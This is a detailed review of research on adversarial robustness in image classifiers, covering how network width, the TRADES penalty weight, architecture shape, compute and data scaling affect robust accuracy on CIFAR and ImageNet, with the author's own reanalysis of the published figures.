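Wu and colleagues argue that natural accuracy trades off against stability, and that robust accuracy results from both. Zhang and colleagues and several other groups had described a trade-off between natural and robust accuracy instead. Wu and colleagues reason that an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly, so the two accuracies are linked. If natural accuracy fell to zero, robust accuracy would too, and each additional correctly classified image is another that could be robust.

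A network that answers "cat" for every picture has a stability of 100%, since no attack can change its answer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its natural and robust accuracy are both 10%. An untrained network that always gives the same label is just as stable, and Wu and colleagues found that stability declines during training as the network learns to tell classes apart. They attribute robust overfitting mainly to this decline, not to worse performance on natural images.

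The paper's TRADES experiments support the argument. At each of three widths, every increase in λ lowered natural accuracy and raised stability. Robust accuracy, however, did not always rise as natural accuracy fell. In WRN-34-1, raising λ above 9 reduced both.

The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because the boundary error already isolates the images that are correct but unstable. The new trade-off between natural accuracy and stability describes the effect of changing λ while the data and architecture stay fixed, and other changes can avoid it. Wu and colleagues measured nine published robust models and found that the method of Carmon and colleagues, which adds unlabelled photographs, improved both natural accuracy and stability. Pre-training on other data mainly helped natural accuracy and slightly hurt stability, while a method called hypersphere embedding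 mainly helped stability.

### Three widths and six penalty weights

The main experiment used TRADES on WRN-34-1, WRN-34-5 and WRN-34-10, with λ set to 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. Wu and colleagues repeated each combination three times and reported the average and the spread. All networks trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images.

The learning-rate schedule and the test attack both affect the scores. Earlier work divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 75 and 90, whereas Wu and colleagues halved it after every epoch from the 75th on. They describe this as an early-stopped version of the TRADES schedule that avoids most of the robust overfitting. They tested with 20 steps of PGD under the 8/255 bound, using a step size of 0.007 because they found the usual 0.003 less effective. In an early version of the paper, one WRN-34-10 scored 58.84% with the smaller step and 57.19% with the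 larger.

At λ = 6, Wu and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Network | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| WRN-34-5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |

Widening from 1 to 5 lowered stability by about one point but raised natural accuracy by eight, so robust accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Widening from 5 to 10 lowered stability by another point but raised natural accuracy by only half a point, and robust accuracy fell by 0.27. That drop is too small to trust, because the spread across the three runs of WRN-34-10 was 0.39 points for robust accuracy and 0.80 for natural accuracy. Quadrupling the parameters brought no visible gain under this attack at this λ.

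Raising λ changed the picture for the wide networks:

| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 9 | **48.01%** | 55.34% | 55.29% |
| 12 | 47.87% | **55.61%** | 55.98% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | **56.43%** |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% |

The entries are robust accuracies under 20-step PGD, with the best for each network in bold. The best λ was 9 for WRN-34-1, 12 for WRN-34-5 and 18 for WRN-34-10. At λ = 18, WRN-34-10 was 2.25 points more robust than at λ = 6 and a point more robust than WRN-34-5 at the same setting.

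The peaks are fairly flat. Every λ from 9 to 21 gave a result within 0.3 points of the best for WRN-34-5, as did every λ from 12 to 21 within half a point for WRN-34-10. The exact peaks at 9, 12 and 18 are therefore less certain than the broader finding that λ = 6 is too low for the two wider networks and that a high λ harms only the narrow one.

The three measures together explain why the best λ moves. These are the changes, in percentage points, when λ goes from 6 to 18:

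| Network | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | −6.13 | +5.30 | −0.79 |
| WRN-34-5 | −4.47 | +5.50 | +0.98 |
| WRN-34-10 | −2.69 | +4.79 | +2.25 |

Tripling the penalty raised every network's stability by roughly five points, but it lowered natural accuracy by more than six points in WRN-34-1 and by fewer than three in WRN-34-10. So a wide network can be trained with a heavier penalty and lose less natural accuracy than a narrow one. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks must sacrifice performance on natural images to become robust, and it suggests that the two accounts of width conflict less than the papers' titles imply.

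Wu and colleagues argue that a penalty weight λ tuned on a small network is too small for a wide one, so comparing the two at the same λ makes the wide network look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues, for example, chose λ on the small ResNet-18 and applied it to WRN-34-10 because adversarial training of wide networks takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to a local Lipschitz constant that grows with width, and they propose Width Adjusted Regularization, which raises λ automatically during training.

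### Standard adversarial training with λ above 1

TRADES uses its own penalty, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the general loss, in which λ = 1 is standard adversarial training. Rearranging that loss shows what a larger λ means here:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,[L(\hat{x},y) - L(x,y)] \;=\; \lambda\, L(\hat{x},y) - (\lambda - 1)\, L(x,y)$$

At λ = 2, the total is twice the attacked loss minus the natural loss. Lowering the natural loss alone therefore raises the total, which falls only if the attacked loss falls too. The penalty is positive only if the attack raises the loss. Early in training, a short PGD run sometimes ends at an image with a lower loss than the original, so Wu and colleagues set the penalty to zero in those cases.

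The robust accuracies under 20-step PGD again peaked at a higher λ in wider networks:

| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| 1.25 | **49.24%** | 53.10% | 51.97% |
| 1.50 | 49.11% | 54.15% | 53.25% |
| 1.75 | 48.32% | **54.36%** | 53.65% |
| 2.00 | 47.44% | 54.10% | **55.78%** |

At λ = 1, WRN-34-10 had a stability of 61.62%, compared with 66.48% for WRN-34-1 and 62.23% for WRN-34-5. Its natural accuracy was about the same as that of WRN-34-5, and its robust accuracy was 0.75 points lower. Doubling λ raised WRN-34-10's robust accuracy by 5.66 points and lowered its natural accuracy by only 0.21 points. The robustness gain was much larger than with TRADES, probably because λ = 1 gives far less protection to begin with. The best λ for WRN-34-10 was the largest that Wu and colleagues tried, so a larger one might do better.

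The 55.78% figure needs some caution. Between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 rose by 2.13 points, but its natural accuracy fell by 0.11 points and its stability rose by only 0.04. By the formula above, this is possible only if the share of images that are both wrong and unstable jumped from 2.46% to 4.66%, and no similar jump occurred elsewhere in that series. One of the published figures may be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' earlier run of the same experiment, the corresponding robust accuracy was 54.75% and stability was 67.58%, which fit the pattern. In that run, λ = 2 was still the best setting for WRN-34-10, but the network beat the best WRN-34-5 by only 0.01 points.

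### Other attacks give a milder result

Wu and colleagues also tested the TRADES networks with three attacks other than PGD. FAB and Square Attack are both parts of AutoAttack. C&W, by Carlini and Wagner, targets the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. The PGD figures differ slightly from those above because Wu and colleagues reran the attack from random starting points.

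| Attack | WRN-34-5, λ = 6 | WRN-34-10, λ = 6 | WRN-34-10, λ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50% | 54.23% | 56.29% |
| C&W | 53.14% | 54.02% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% | 54.06% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% | 58.04% |

At λ = 6, WRN-34-5 beat WRN-34-10 only under PGD. The wider network led by 0.55 to 0.88 points under the other three attacks, even though this λ is supposedly too low for it. This weakens the claim that widening can lower robust accuracy outright. The advice to raise λ holds up better, since doing so improved WRN-34-10 under all four attacks, but the gain ranged from 2.06 points under PGD to 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under C&W and 0.40 under Square.

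Wu and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES at λ = 21. Against the full AutoAttack, it kept 54.73% accuracy with a perturbation bound of 0.031 and 54.28% with the slightly larger bound of 8/255. The original TRADES network kept 53.08% at 0.031. Not all of the 1.65-point difference comes from λ, because the new network also used the gentler learning-rate schedule, and Rice and colleagues had shown how much robust accuracy depends on when training stops.

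### CIFAR-100, DenseNet and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained the same three widths on it with TRADES at three settings of λ. These are the robust accuracies under 20-step PGD:

| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | **24.28%** | 30.73% | 30.48% |
| 12 | 24.18% | **31.57%** | 31.75% |
| 18 | 23.99% | 31.38% | **32.98%** |

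The pattern matches CIFAR-10, though the 2.5-point gain for WRN-34-10 is slightly larger. The best λ for that network is again the highest on the grid. The result at λ = 6 depends on the attack in the same way. WRN-34-5 leads by a quarter of a point under PGD but trails under C&W, FAB and Square.

In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The growth rate k is the number of channels each layer adds, so raising k widens the network, though not by the same factor in every layer. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compared 40-layer DenseNets with k = 12 and k = 64. The best λ under PGD was 6 for the narrow network and 12 for the wide one, which agrees with their claim. But the effect was very small, with the wide network scoring 55.51% at λ = 6 and 55.85% at λ = 12. Raising λ to 18 lowered its accuracy under Square Attack by two points. The benefit was clearer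 in their earlier tests on CIFAR-100, where a DenseNet with k = 80 gained 1.1 points when λ went from 6 to 12.

The ImageNet test provides the least evidence. It compares only two networks, both with 50 layers and λ = 1, one with twice the widen factor of the other. Both use fast adversarial training, a method by Wong, Rice and Kolter that needs less computation.

| Network | Natural accuracy (top 5) | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
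|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-1 | 53.24% | 72.29% | 38.34% |
| WRN-50-2 | 66.67% | 70.10% | 51.65% |

Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores. Wu and colleagues cite the result as confirmation because natural accuracy rose with width and stability fell. But stability fell by 2.2 points, while natural accuracy rose by 13.4 and robust accuracy by 13.3, which is strong evidence that width improves robustness. Wu and colleagues did not vary λ here, so the result is not evidence about its effect. They also don't state the attack or the bound behind these robust accuracies, so the figures are hard to compare with other ImageNet results.

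The best λ depends on the rest of the training recipe as well as on width. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the network's weights as well as its input images during training, and its usual penalty weight is also 6. For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 59.01% at λ = 6, 59.34% at λ = 12 and 58.72% at λ = 18. Raising λ from 6 to 12 thus added a third of a point of robust accuracy, but natural accuracy fell 3.6 points, from 84.82% to 81.20%.

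### How the claim changed between 2020 and 2021

Wu and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in October 2020 and the third in August 2021, and their argument became more careful over time. In an early version, they reported the "counter-intuitive conclusion that the increased network width may not help robustness" and said that wide networks gained little robustness, or even lost some, mainly because they were less stable.

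The NeurIPS abstract drops that conclusion. Wu and colleagues now say that "with the same λ" a wider network has better natural accuracy but worse stability, which could make it less robust overall. They now criticize the practice of choosing λ on a small network and reusing it on a large one. Their experiments support this narrower claim much better. It also makes the title's question one about tuning, since a wide network with a suitable λ was the most robust in their main CIFAR-10 experiment.

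The TRADES results themselves also changed between the versions:

| Version and setting | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, λ = 6 | 47.70% | 55.88% | 57.19% |
| Early version, best λ | 47.70% (λ = 6) | 56.38% (λ = 12) | 58.11% (λ = 21) |
| NeurIPS version, λ = 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| NeurIPS version, best λ | 48.01% (λ = 9) | 55.61% (λ = 12) | 56.43% (λ = 18) |

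In the early table WRN-34-10 beat WRN-34-5 at every λ, by 1.3 points at λ = 6, so the bolder wording had the weaker support. Wu and colleagues relied instead on separate training runs with the older learning-rate schedule, in which a widen factor of 5 did slightly better than 10. Raising λ improved WRN-34-10 by 0.9 points in the early table and 2.25 in the later one. Both tables use the same attack, bound, depth and number of epochs, but the batch size rose from 64 to 128 images. WRN-34-10 at λ = 6 scored three points lower in the later table, a larger difference than tuning λ made in either. In both tables, stability fell with width at every λ, and the best λ rose with width.

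In the NeurIPS version, Wu and colleagues also kept their earlier statement that "wider models are actually more vulnerable to adversarial perturbation". This is true of stability as they define it, but in their main experiment, WRN-34-10's test accuracy under attack was 6.4 percentage points higher than WRN-34-1's at the same λ of 6.

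## The case that extra size is a poor use of compute

Wu and colleagues kept the wide network and changed the penalty. Other researchers question whether the network needs to be so large. They accept that adversarial training needs some capacity, but find that many parameters in the usual wide networks add little robustness and some reduce it. Their evidence is partly about where in a network the parameters are, and partly from fitted laws for how fast robust accuracy rises with compute.

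### Slimming the last stage

A wide residual network has three groups of blocks, called stages, which normally share one widen factor. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) set the depth and width of each stage separately. They started from WRN-34-10, used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

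One study first searched over depth, training all 125 networks whose three stages each had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and the robustness of networks with about 20 million differed by around six points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had 22 million parameters, with nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. The standard WRN-34-10, with twice as many parameters, ranked 45th.

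The width experiments narrowed one stage at a time and kept the other two at a width factor of 10. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy. Narrowing the last stage raised it until the factor reached 4, but narrowing further to 2 lowered it again. The network with factors 10, 10 and 4 had about 54% accuracy under PGD with 17 million parameters, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10 with 46 million.

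The last stage of WRN-34-10 has the most channels, so it holds about 35 million of the network's 46 million weights. But it does only about a third of the computation, because its feature maps are only 8 by 8 and each filter is applied at few positions. Reducing this stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 removes 63% of the network's parameters but only a little over a quarter of its computation.

The last stage is still necessary, because removing it lowered robust accuracy to two points below that of WRN-34-10. Huang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of their best depth and width settings, and none beat cutting the width alone.

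### Scaling up the slimmer shape

Huang and colleagues then multiplied all three widen factors by a common ratio, keeping the proportions 10 : 10 : 4.

| Widen factors by stage | Parameters | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
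| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The first doubling of width added 3.17 points of robust accuracy, the second 0.92 and the third 0.36. Natural accuracy rose by 3.70, 2.69 and 1.12 points over the same steps. The three largest networks can't be ranked reliably, because the gap between them is smaller than the gap between the 10-10-4 network's two scores, about 54% in the width search and 54.99% in this table. The results lower in the table are clearer, and they show that a network with 4 million parameters and a narrow last stage did better under this attack than the standard WRN-34-10.

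Huang and colleagues named the largest version WRN-34-R and compared it with WRN-34-12, an ordinary network with almost the same number of parameters. They used standard adversarial training and TRADES, as well as MART, which gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies, and RST, which adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The figures come from the saved copy of each network that did best under the PGD attack.

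| Training method | WRN-34-12, PGD | WRN-34-R, PGD | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.09% | 55.35% | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 56.01% | 57.66% | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 57.95% | 59.13% | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| RST | 65.56% | 66.51% | 60.96% | 61.56% |

The reshaped network did better in every comparison, but its 2.26-point lead under PGD with standard training shrank to 0.85 under AutoAttack. The search ranked shapes by PGD accuracy, so it probably overstates the benefit of reshaping. The networks are also matched only on parameter count. Most of WRN-34-R's width is in the first two stages, where the feature maps are large, so it needs about twice as much arithmetic per image as WRN-34-12 and, unlike the 17-million-parameter network, doesn't save compute.

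The same cut helped other architectures slightly. Under AutoAttack, a slimmed VGG-11 gained 0.81 points and a slimmed DenseNet-121 gained 0.20, both with fewer parameters. A slimmed network from an automated architecture search also improved, but its published AutoAttack and C&W scores match those of the slimmed DenseNet to two decimals, so one set may be a copying error. On ImageNet, reshaping a ResNet-50 without changing its parameter count raised its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 from 30.48% to 31.14%.

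### The penalty weight stayed fixed

Huang and colleagues did not retune λ. They searched with standard adversarial training (λ = 1) and ran the other methods with the hyperparameters from the original papers. Wu and colleagues had found λ = 1 far too low for WRN-34-10. A slimmer last stage may therefore partly make up for a penalty that is too weak, and the search can't show whether 10-10-4 would still beat 10-10-10 with λ tuned for each.

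Huang and colleagues see reshaping the network and using a heavier penalty as alternatives. They argue that a slimmer last stage lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, so it gives the stability that Wu and colleagues get from a heavier penalty. Their one direct comparison favours reshaping. With the 500,000 extra photographs, WRN-34-R kept 61.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 60.65% for a WRN-34-15 that Wu and colleagues had trained with a heavier penalty. The WRN-34-15 is larger, at roughly 104 million parameters by the square rule. But the 0.91-point lead doesn't settle which remedy is better, because the two groups used different training recipes and weight averaging alone raised WRN-34-R to 62.54%.

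### Later searches over network shape

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) repeated the search on a larger scale, with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10. It found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width, but robustness differed widely between networks that used the same amount of compute. The best networks again had a small last stage, with widen factors in a ratio of about 2 : 2.5 : 1.

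The search also compared depth with width at a fixed number of operations per image. Robust accuracy rose as depth increased relative to width, peaked when the ratio of total blocks to total widen factors was about 7 to 3, and then dropped quickly. One network built to this ratio needs about 5 billion operations per image and was more robust than WRN-70-16, which needs 38.8 billion.

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet with networks of about 26 million parameters. Its ratio of width to depth is the number of channels in a stage divided by the number of blocks, averaged over every stage but the last. Natural and robust accuracy both fell as this ratio rose, and the best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The ratio is 32 for the standard ResNet-50, 48 for WRN-34-10 and about 35 for WRN-70-16. The best range may not apply to CIFAR, where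 the images and blocks differ, but it suggests that the usual robust networks are too wide for their depth.

Extra width can still help in some parts of a network. Peng and colleagues widened only the first layer of ResNet-50, from 64 to 96 channels, and gained 1.47 points under a ten-step PGD attack with about 10,000 extra parameters.

### A law for compute: 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much robust accuracy a larger training budget buys. They measured the budget in FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations that training takes. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU hours, and varied:

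- the architecture (WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 or WRN-70-16) and the activation function;
- the loss (standard adversarial training or TRADES);
- the number of PGD steps in training, from 1 to 10;
- the length of training, 100 epochs or 400, with weight averaging only in the longer runs;
- the data, with or without a million generated images.

They divided the range of FLOPs into 19 equal bins, kept the run with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law to these winners:

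$$\text{accuracy} \;=\; 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, so a network with 60% robust accuracy would reach 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times the original compute. Carbon emissions scale with compute to the power 0.95, so the same tenfold increase multiplies them by about nine.

The long extrapolation is unreliable, partly because of rounding. An exponent rounded to 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so going from 60% to 70% could take anywhere from about 29,000 to about 25 trillion times as much compute. The fit also uses at most 19 points over two orders of magnitude, and its R² of 0.76 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

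Debenedetti and colleagues also fell short of an earlier result when they rebuilt a WRN-70-16 recipe that Gowal and colleagues had published in 2021, reaching 59.92% under AutoAttack instead of 63.58%. They could not find the cause. That recipe is among the most compute-intensive in the set, so a shortfall there would flatten the fitted curve. Wang and colleagues passed 70% with the same architecture and more and better generated images, using far less than five million times the compute. The law therefore describes one pipeline with at most a million extra images, not a general limit on what compute can achieve.

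It is also weak evidence about width, because extra compute could mean more epochs or attack steps as well as a larger network, and no network in the set had a widen factor below 10. A second model, which predicted accuracy from the training settings, is more useful for judging width. In that model, generated data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters mattered most. Accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging when training used no generated images, but when generated images were included, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

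### Separate terms for size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues put the interaction between size and data into a formula. They trained eight wide residual networks, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million, on 5 to 100 million generated images that each network saw roughly once. They did this for images of several qualities and then fitted the loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and q for the images' FID, where lower is better, the second of their three versions is

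$$L \;=\; \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} \;+\; \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} \;+\; 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less. A second fit converts the loss L into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is about 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

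Training costs about 7,822 × N × D operations, so a network with a third of the parameters can see three times as many images for the same money. Suppose a budget allows WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, to see 100 million images of the best quality available, an FID of 1.65. WRN-82-8 has 79 million parameters and could see 338 million. The formula gives:

| Network | Size term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Predicted accuracy (40-step PGD) |
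|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 0.0635 | 0.1088 | 0.5610 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| WRN-82-8 | 0.0851 | 0.0822 | 0.5610 | 0.728 | 71.2% |

The smaller network does worse on the first term, but its advantage on the second is larger. The floor is several times larger than the other two terms together, so large changes in the budget have little effect on accuracy.

The same terms give the best split of compute between parameters and images. One per cent more of either takes the same extra compute, so the split is best when both lower the loss equally. For WRN-70-16 in this example, one per cent more images lowers the loss by about 0.00025, while one per cent more parameters lowers it by only 0.00015. For WRN-82-8 the reductions are almost equal, at 0.00019 and 0.00020. The best network size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With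 ten times the compute, the best network should therefore be about three times as large and train on slightly more than three times as many images.

This balance depends on data quality, and a larger share of any new compute should go to the network when the extra images are poor. In another version of the analysis, which takes the best combination directly from the training curves, the exponent for network size was 0.56 with good images and 0.73 with the worst ones.

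### Testing the split

According to the formula, WRN-82-8 was the best size for the compute that Wang and colleagues had spent on their WRN-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger network. It also needs less than a third of the arithmetic to classify an image. Under all three versions of the law, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

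However, their record-setting network, WRN-94-16, is large. They trained it on 500 million images, counting repeats, and its AutoAttack accuracy is about two points higher than that of WRN-82-8. They advise increasing network size and data together, and a large network is wasteful only when it is trained on too few images.

The law is also less accurate for small networks trained on large datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs in which networks below 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted there. WRN-28-4, for example, had a higher loss than the formula predicts when the dataset was large, as one would expect from Mądry and colleagues' capacity argument. Including the excluded runs changed the law's constants only slightly.

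The formula counts parameters and ignores shape, so it gives the same prediction for a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one of equal size. WRN-82-8 is half as wide as WRN-70-16 and 12 layers deeper, and it was trained on more images, so width alone can't explain why it did better. Its ratio of channels to blocks is about 15 by Peng and colleagues' formula, close to the range they recommend for ImageNet, so part of the gain may come from a better shape.

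Bartoldson and colleagues also held the TRADES weight at 5 for every network, and the loss they fitted includes that weight. If Wu and colleagues are right that wider networks need a heavier penalty, the largest networks in the fit were trained with too light a penalty. The fitted law would then understate the value of size, and the best split of compute would shift towards larger networks.

### The plateau near 90%

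With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which converts to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. With images as good as the best generator's (FID 1.65), the floor is 0.561 and the accuracy ceiling is about 84%. The third version of the law has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, or about 87% by the same conversion. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, and none of the networks used to fit the law came close to it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

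To see whether the ceiling came from the images or from the formula, the researchers took the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified after AutoAttack changed them. Three members of the team classified each attacked image and then its original. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, classified only the attacked images. People were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming the other 7,371 images would all be classified correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

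Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

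The human result closely matches the predicted plateau of about 90%, but the match may be partly luck. The sample was only three colleagues from one laboratory. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the result measures how often its changes happen to mislead people, not how well people would withstand an attack on human vision. The evidence that some attacked images no longer fit their labels is stronger than the evidence for any particular ceiling.

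### Scaling studies since 2024

The newer studies measure the effect of size in other settings, and none of them repeats the CIFAR-10 fits. The most favourable to size is *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 image classifiers with ordinary changes such as masks, noise and shifts of style. It measured the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. Ten times as many parameters lowered that share by 13.4 points on average, and ten times as much training data lowered it by 3.2.

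That contrasts sharply with Debenedetti and colleagues' law, but the two measure different things. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, the attacker could not see inside the network and could change the input by any amount, and most of the networks had no adversarial training. Larger networks had also usually trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59), so neither slope isolates the effect of a single factor. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale.

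*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers the case where training images are scarce. It fine-tunes pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million parameters with adversarial training, in 1,440 configurations across six datasets. Adversarial pretraining helped most when compute was limited, but its advantage shrank in larger architectures. TRADES beat standard adversarial training overall, by the widest margin in large models. That fits Wu and colleagues' view that the choice of penalty matters more as networks grow, although the study compares two losses rather than a range of penalty weights.

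For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also found that larger models needed more compute to reach the same robustness as smaller ones. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round took more FLOPs, and so did the training as a whole. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated how fast this compute grows for spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. The compute needed to keep attack success below 10% rose roughly as model size to the power 0.6, with estimates from 0.55 to 0.66 when one size at a time was left out. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much compute for its defence. Its initial training on general text takes ten times as much, so the defence takes a smaller share of the total compute in a larger model, even though the absolute amount rises.

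## Does perturbation stability really fall as networks widen?

Huang and colleagues argue that reshaping a network gives it the stability that Wu and colleagues get from a heavier penalty. Both remedies are based on the premise that ordinary widening lowers stability. It does at every λ in Wu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments, by their definition of stability. But that definition counts stable predictions whether they are right or wrong, so a network can score higher by making more mistakes.

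### Wrong predictions that do not change

Subtracting robust accuracy from stability leaves the images that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after the attack. Wu and colleagues don't report this share, but it follows from their averages for TRADES at λ = 6:

| Share of test images | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and unchanged (robust accuracy) | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
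| Wrong and unchanged | 21.52% | 13.82% | 13.07% |
| Total (perturbation stability) | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |

WRN-34-1 has the highest stability only because it makes more wrong predictions that stay the same under attack. Compared with WRN-34-10, it has 8.45 points more of these and 6.37 points fewer correct predictions that stay the same, so its stability is 2.08 points higher.

Wrong predictions raise perturbation stability because the attack rarely changes them. About 91% of WRN-34-1's wrong predictions stayed the same, but only 63% of its correct ones did. A network that learns to classify more images correctly therefore tends to lose stability even if it resists the attack as well as before. If WRN-34-1 had the natural accuracy of WRN-34-10 but kept these two rates, its stability would be 66.9%, slightly below the wider network's 67.25%. The difference in natural accuracy is thus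 enough to explain the whole fall in stability between these two widths.

### Stability among correctly classified images

Dividing robust accuracy by natural accuracy removes the wrong predictions from the count. The result is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, or conditional stability, a term that Wu and colleagues do not use. These values come from their published averages under 20-step PGD, and bold marks the λ at which each network had its highest robust accuracy:

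| Loss and λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 6 | 62.7% | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| TRADES, 9 | **65.1%** | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| TRADES, 12 | 66.2% | **68.2%** | 67.0% |
| TRADES, 15 | 66.4% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| TRADES, 18 | 67.0% | 69.3% | **68.6%** |
| TRADES, 21 | 67.1% | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| General loss, 1 | 62.1% | 59.3% | 58.5% |
| General loss, 1.25 | **66.5%** | 62.7% | 60.3% |
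| General loss, 1.5 | 68.1% | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| General loss, 1.75 | 68.4% | **64.8%** | 62.7% |
| General loss, 2 | 68.1% | 64.8% | **65.3%** |

With TRADES, conditional stability did not fall steadily with width. At every λ, it rose from widen factor 1 to 5, then dropped by about a point from 5 to 10, but was still higher for WRN-34-10 than for WRN-34-1. The drop appeared at all six settings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though a one-point drop in a single row would mean little given how much the runs of WRN-34-10 varied.

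With standard adversarial training, which is the general loss at λ = 1, conditional stability did fall at both widening steps, as it did at λ = 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. At λ = 1, the extra mistakes of WRN-34-1 explain only about 1.6 points of the 4.9-point gap in stability between it and WRN-34-10. Widening from width 1 to width 10 added 8.32 points of natural accuracy but only 2.13 of robust accuracy, whereas with TRADES at λ = 6 it added 8.64 and 6.37.

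The comparison changes again when each network uses its own best λ. With TRADES, raw stability then stays at about 72% (71.92%, 72.00% and 72.04% for widen factors 1, 5 and 10), while conditional stability rises from 65.1% to 68.6%. Wu and colleagues remark that stability gives a clear hint for choosing λ, and in these runs the best λ at each width was the one that brought stability to about 72%.

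With the general loss, stability falls as networks widen even at the best settings, from 70.34% to 67.31% and then 65.71%. Conditional stability falls from 66.5% to 64.8% and then rises slightly to 65.3%, but that rise depends on the doubtful robust accuracy of 55.78% for WRN-34-10 at λ = 2. If the share of images that are both wrong and unstable had stayed the same as at λ = 1.75, robust accuracy would be about 53.6% and conditional stability about 62.7%.

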